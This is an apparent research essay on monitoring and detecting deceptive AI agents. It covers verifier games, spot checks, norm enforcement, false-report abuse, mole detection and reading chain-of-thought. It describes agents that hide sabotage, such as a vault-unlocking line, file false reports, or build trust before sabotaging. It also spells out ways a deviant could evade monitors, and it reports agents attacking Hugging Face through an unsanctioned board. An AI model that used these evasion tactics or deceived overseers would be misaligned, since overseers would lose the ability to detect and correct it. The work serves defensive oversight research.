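For a maths problem, it may not matter whether the translator replaces the reasoning, because the verifier can judge the new argument on its merits. It matters more when the danger is that the solver is also pursuing another goal. Suppose a solver writes a program to schedule warehouse deliveries, and its rough notes mention an extra line of code that will unlock the vault at midnight. The translator explains the scheduling and leaves out the extra line. If the verifier has learned only to judge whether deliveries arrive on time, it will accept the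 program. Like the robot that goes to the permitted shelf to damage the box there, this deviant does its visible task correctly.

Separating the solver from the translator may still help the team see the solver's intent. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning to look good could teach the model to hide its intentions. If only the translator is rewarded for the verifier's approval, the solver has less incentive to clean up its notes, and a monitor can read them alongside the translation. In the example, the monitor would find the line about the vault.

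This protection depends on the notes being readable and complete. In the 2024 experiment, training for correctness alone made solutions hard to read. Notes can also omit what influenced an answer. Sivakumaran and colleagues tested for such omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as a user's guess at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the original models mentioned it between 45% and 76% of the time, depending on the model and the test. Training only for correctness reduced that rate by an average of 1.8 percentage points. These models had no secret goal, and a deviant would have more reason to omit what influenced its answer.

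A team can also check the work without knowing how the solver produced it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a person who checks randomly chosen parts of a claim, such as individual entries in a conference schedule. Because the choice is random, a deceptive model can't steer the checks away from its errors, however persuasive its explanation is.

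Suppose a schedule has 500 entries and a person checks 30. If 50 entries are wrong, the person has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one is wrong, the chance is 6%, so a deviant does best to confine the damage to a single entry, much as the later sneaky solutions did. More checks would catch more errors, but the person may also object to correct entries. If that happens for 1% of them, a perfect schedule already has a 26% chance of drawing at least one objection in 30 checks.

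Random checks also test only the claim someone chose to make. They could catch the extra line in the delivery program only if the claim were that the program schedules deliveries and does nothing else. That claim is harder to check than whether the deliveries arrive on time, and a team may have no examples with known answers for training a verifier.

A verifier that can ask questions has more ways to expose an error than one that reads a single finished proof. Hammond and Adam-Day tested this on programs into which they had inserted subtle bugs, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier. Accuracy improved most, by around 11% over a verifier trained alone, when the verifier could question one prover over several turns or cross-examine two. Cross-examination also left the fewest programs that the verifier always misjudged. But a different training method greatly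 improved the verifier working alone, so questioning may not explain all of the improvement. The bugs made the programs fail their tests, so the experiment did not cover programs that pass their tests but do something harmful.

Training a verifier this way also produces a model that is good at misleading it. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that such skills could also be used to manipulate people. The risk is greater when the helpful and sneaky provers are one model with two prompts, because anyone who controls the deployed model's prompt might be able to bring back the sneaky behaviour. A team could instead train the sneaky prover as a separate model and never deploy it. Kirchner and colleagues used separate sneaky provers to test their finished verifiers, but not in the main training rounds.

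## Can groups of language-model agents keep such a norm?

A legibility norm has little effect unless someone notices breaches and responds to them. In the warehouse, an observer with cameras did this. Language-model agents often work where no single observer can check everyone, so they may have to watch one another. Each agent then needs to know whether the others would act if someone broke a rule.

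### How trivial rules reveal enforcement

If serious breaches are rare, members seldom learn whether their group still responds to rule-breaking. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that trivial rules can help. They call a rule *important* if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and *silly* if it doesn't, as with many dress codes. A silly rule may still mean a great deal to the people who keep it. Awá men in Brazil, for example, are expected to use only dark feathers on their arrows, and villagers mock the one man who uses bright ones. Anyone who sees the mockery learns that the group still responds to rule-breaking.

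In the model, each interaction involves a potential victim and a bystander, who are both group members, and an outsider who may break a rule. Some members always punish violations and lose a small amount in every interaction to signal this, while the rest never punish. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. The victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys an important rule and loses 1 otherwise, but a silly rule doesn't affect the victim's payoff. Anyone may leave the group for a payoff of 0, so, ignoring the loss from signalling, membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the members punish.

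Members don't know how many of the others are punishers, so they estimate it from those they meet:

estimated share = (a + punishers met) ÷ (a + b + all members met)

The numbers a and b represent a member's initial belief about the share of punishers. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.8, a member starts with an estimate of 60% but has little confidence in it. If the first person it meets is not a punisher, the estimate falls to 1.2 ÷ 3 = 40%, which is a reason to leave. If nine silly interactions accompany each important one, and six of the ten people it meets are punishers, its estimate is 7.2 ÷ 12 = 60%, and it risked no loss as a victim in nine of those meetings.

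If signalling is free, a group with enough silly rules removes almost all the disadvantage of not knowing the true share. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this by considering a member that stays for 1 ÷ √(1 − d) interactions before deciding whether to leave, where d is the proportion of interactions governed by silly rules. When d is 0.9999, the member sees 100 interactions, of which 0.01 on average are important.

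The researchers then simulated groups of 100 members in three situations:

- **Members rightly believed that 60% punished, and were confident of it.** Silly rules only added costs. When each signal cost 0.02, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed. If nine interactions in ten are silly, a punisher pays 0.2 in signals for every important interaction, which brings it an average gain of only 0.1.
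- **60% punished, but members had lost confidence.** When signals were cheap, about 75% of the groups with nine silly interactions in ten survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members, even when they survived.
- **The share of punishers had really fallen to 40%.** Groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner. This was the better outcome, because membership no longer paid.

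A legibility norm could provide similar evidence, because robots can break it on every trip. If teammates challenge a robot that needlessly takes the middle corridor, everyone learns that the team would probably also challenge a robot at the vault door.

However, this makes the group's enforcement readable, not any one member's intent. The rule-breakers in the model are outsiders, and the punishers signal honestly. A deviant inside the team could challenge every robot in the middle corridor while planning to rob the vault. It could also use the same evidence to learn when its teammates had stopped responding to breaches.

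### Learning to punish

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a silly rule also helps agents learn to enforce rules. Eight agents at a time gathered berries on a grid, learning only from rewards. One type of berry was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate one, each berry it ate was worth 1 point instead of 4.

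Agents could also punish one another with a beam, in which case the punisher lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target had eaten a forbidden berry, the punisher received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Some populations had no forbidden berries, some had a taboo on only the poisonous type, and others had taboos on both the poisonous type and a harmless one.

Without a taboo, the agents did not learn to avoid the poison. Those with two taboos avoided it better than those with one, even though the second taboo was on a harmless berry. This is probably because they had more practice at punishing early on, so breaking a taboo became risky sooner. The second taboo also kept populations from relapsing into punishing innocent agents, as some with one taboo did.

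The second taboo increased the group's total reward only in the middle of training, partly because each successful punishment still reduced that total by 20 points. The result also depends on an unusually clear signal, since the environment changed the colour of any agent that broke a taboo. The other agents never had to interpret an ambiguous act or ask why the agent had done it.

### When agents report one another

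Language-model agents can describe and report a breach, but they can also lie about it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied both possibilities in three simulated settings, where agents marketed products on social media, competed to give the better chatbot answer, or fished from a shared lake. Each setting had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Agents could report one another, and an agent that the platform removed earned nothing more.

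Half the agents in each simulation were deviants. Some ran on a model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Others were prompted to win at all costs, in some versions with hints or direct instructions to abuse the reporting system. A separate model read the agents' recent actions and judged whether they had broken a norm. Its judgments matched those of a more expensive judge for 81% to 89% of agents.

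At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. The fine-tuned deviants broke the norms more often than honest agents did. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they also filed many false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained them to do so. In those settings, the platform removed honest agents almost as fast as deviants.

The researchers then tried four other responses. The simplest was to have a very small model check each report and remove the accused agent only if it confirmed a breach. A harsher version also removed the reporter if the check failed, which punished honest mistakes as severely as lies. The other two gave each agent a reputation as a reporter:

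reputation = (2 + confirmed reports) ÷ (3 + confirmed reports + rejected reports)

Every agent starts with a reputation of two-thirds. When several agents report the same suspect, the platform adds up the reporters' reputations and checks the suspect once the total reaches two-thirds. If an agent keeps making false reports, the platform eventually ignores its reports unless other agents support them.

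A deviant can keep up this reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. With ten of each, its reputation is still 12 ÷ 23 = 0.52. The last version makes each further false report count for more. If the first counts as three rejections, the second as six and so on, the same deviant drops to 12 ÷ 178 = 0.07. An honest agent with ten confirmed reports and one mistake keeps 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75, enough for its report alone to trigger a check.

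The table compares how well each response removed violators while sparing compliant agents over 15 rounds. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher is better.

| Response to a report | Marketing, fine-tuned deviants | Chatbots, fine-tuned deviants | Fishing, fine-tuned deviants | Marketing, told to abuse reports | Chatbots, told to abuse reports | Fishing, told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
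| Remove the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Use reputations | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Use reputations with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Removing false reporters worked best against deviants instructed to abuse the system, because those deviants lied so often. But it did worse than chance against fine-tuned deviants in the chatbot setting. Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations tested, so they are a safer choice for a team that doesn't know what kind of deviant it faces.

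Ye and Steinhardt counted an agent as a violator if it broke a norm at least once, whatever the reason, so these scores don't measure intent. A deviant that followed every norm while waiting for an opportunity would have counted as compliant.

The agents could adapt during a simulation, since they saw their rewards and remembered the last five rounds. The fine-tuned deviants' reports also varied by setting. They were mostly accurate in the fishing simulation, probably because a rival that overfished reduced the deviants' own future catch. But the researchers did not train any agents against the improved systems, so the scores may not hold for deviants that have learned how the systems work.

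A deviant that knew about the reputations might report many trivial breaches truthfully before making one important false accusation. With 30 confirmed reports, it would still have a reputation of 0.89 after the first lie. Silly rules would make this easier by providing plenty of breaches to report, though they would also give honest agents more chances to prove reliable. The lie would still have to get past the model that checks reports, but Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary might attack that model directly.

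### Newcomers that misunderstand the norm

The agents in those simulations knew the norms because their instructions stated them. An honest new member that has to work out the norms from other agents' reactions may look like a deviant. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) introduced an honest newcomer to two established agents that discussed exam questions. The established agents shared their answers only if the newcomer followed an unstated rule, such as including a certain symbol, and they never explained a refusal.

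Even with a leading model and a memory of earlier discussions, the newcomer did not reliably learn such rules. Adding a component that looked for norms helped a great deal, but the newcomer then also copied habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the rule required only a single symbol, but the newcomer concluded that it also had to use a triangle and two particular words.

The researchers then limited answers to 200 words and gave the established agents wasteful habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer kept these habits, followed the real rule less often, and answered fewer questions correctly. The performance of the strongest model they used to look for norms fell by more than half on both measures.

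The study included no deviants, and the established agents followed a fixed script to enforce the rule. Its results still suggest that a team should state a legibility norm explicitly. A newcomer that tries to infer the norm might copy the length and tone of its teammates' explanations without learning that its own explanations have to reveal its goal.

### Spotting a deviant in conversation

Even a clearly stated norm may not expose a deviant that sounds cooperative. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) planted one such agent in teams that answered questions, solved maths problems and wrote programs. Depending on the test, the deviant argued for a plausible but inferior answer, presented made-up facts as common knowledge, shifted the discussion to a different question or slowed the team with needless detail.

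The researchers had a model score each agent on six personality traits, including honesty, from its messages to find the deviant. The model then looked for changes in these scores and asked follow-up questions based on what the agent had already said. The table gives the results across three ways of organising the team. *Recall* is the share of deviants that the detector found, and *precision* is the share of flagged agents that were deviants. The second column shows how much each behaviour harmed performance on programming tasks in teams without a leader. These teams solved 84% of the tasks when no deviant was present.

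| Deviant's behaviour | Programming tasks solved | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for an inferior answer | 74% | 74–78% | 81–84% |
| Presented made-up facts | 55% | 66–68% | 77–79% |
| Shifted the question | 51% | 66–70% | 77–79% |
| Slowed the team | 77% | 56–64% | 75–78% |

The detector did better against deviants that didn't try to disguise themselves, with recall as high as 95%. Delay was the hardest to detect, perhaps because a deviant that asks for one more check sounds like a careful teammate. Delay rarely changed the answer much, but on one set of questions it made teams without a leader produce 68% more text.

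Xie and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and precision can't replace it because precision depends on how common deviants are. If the tests included two honest agents for every deviant, the best result in the table would mean that the detector flagged about 7.5% of honest agents. In a team where one agent in 20 was a deviant, about 35% of the agents it flagged would be deviants, instead of 84%.

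The best response to a flagged agent also depends on the task. In tests with the deviant that argued for inferior answers, removing the flagged agent raised accuracy by around 10 points in several settings with knowledge questions or arithmetic, but lowered it on programming tasks. Reminding the agent of its role and task, rather than removing it, raised programming accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The researchers suggest that programming benefited from having more agents, so removing even a real deviant may hurt the team.

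### Reading the record of a whole game

An observer may also notice a deviant by following its actions over time. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026), the observers were language models that read records of a trivia game. Each of 25 teams had three people and an AI assistant. The assistant helped for the first 10 rounds to win the people's trust, then tried to make the team fail for the remaining 15. The observers saw the team's chat, its choices and how much the people trusted each teammate, but not the questions or possible answers.

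Given ten rounds at a time, o3 and GPT-4.1 did best, correctly classifying the assistant's behaviour as helpful or harmful in 82% and 81% of cases, while GPT-4o did no better than guessing. With five rounds, o3 was still correct in 82% of cases. With only one round, every model without extra training classified all behaviour as helpful, so none raised a false alarm or caught any harmful behaviour.

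The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 50 single rounds. It now caught every harmful round but also flagged 17.8% of the helpful ones. To reduce these false alarms, they tried classifying the assistant as malicious only after a certain number of flagged rounds. A threshold of three worked best, with about 78% accuracy.

A fixed threshold for flags becomes less fair to honest assistants the longer the observer watches. If each helpful round had an independent 17.8% chance of a flag, an honest assistant would have about a 26% chance of getting at least three flags in 10 rounds, and about an 85% chance in 25 rounds. For a long record, the observer should compare the assistant's flag rate with that of honest teammates.

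That comparison needs honest teammates, and the study included none. The same assistant produced both the helpful and the harmful rounds, and it was already working towards sabotage when it helped. An observer that labelled its early rounds "helpful" was correct by the study's standard, but had failed to recognise a deviant imitating an honest teammate. The study therefore shows that models can notice when a deviant starts doing harm, but not that they can detect its intent beforehand. Musaffar and colleagues also warn that a deviant trained to fool such observers might succeed.

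### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which may give an observer earlier evidence of intent. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, only the fine-tuned deviants explicitly reasoned about using reports to eliminate competitors. The researchers note that counting explicit reasoning underestimates how often deviants had this strategy, because an agent can follow it without writing it down.

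Incriminating reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence of deviance than its absence is of honesty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of deviants write about their hidden goal and that one honest agent in 1,000 writes something similar, perhaps while considering what a rival might do. If one agent in 20 is a deviant, finding such a passage raises the probability that its writer is a deviant from 5% to about 95%, while finding none lowers it only to about 3%.

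The evidence gets weaker if deviants learn to leave such passages out. Rewarding models for reasoning that looks good could teach them to do this, a risk raised in the work on checkable solutions.

After an incident, investigators can compare agents' reasoning with their actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, so investigators could not identify the participants by board use alone. What an agent wrote could help, since one agent called another's activity malicious and decided not to take part.

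A teammate in the middle of a task would rarely have six days or access to the company's records. The reasons for an action can help prevent harm only if they reach someone who can check them in time.

### What a legibility norm could add

None of these experiments required agents to make their goals clear to an observer. Ye and Steinhardt tested norms about conduct, and Xie and colleagues looked for deviants in ordinary conversation. A legibility norm could instead require each agent to show how its messages serve the team's task, so that the behaviours in *Who's the Mole?* would more often visibly break the norm.

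For example, an agent that wanted to change the question would have to quote the original and explain the change. An agent that stated a fact others would rely on would have to name a source they could open. An agent that asked for another check would have to say what result could change the team's decision, and an agent that recommended an answer would have to compare it with the best alternative.

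Similar requirements could apply to accusations. A reporter might have to name the rule and the message that broke it, which would make false reports easier to reject. Ye and Steinhardt gave the reporter's justification to the model that checked reports, but they did not test how much a stricter format would help.

A deviant can follow the format too, and a language model can easily produce a plausible explanation. Requiring agents to name a source helps only if somebody opens the source. If nobody does, a made-up fact with a made-up source may look more trustworthy than an honest agent's unsupported guess.
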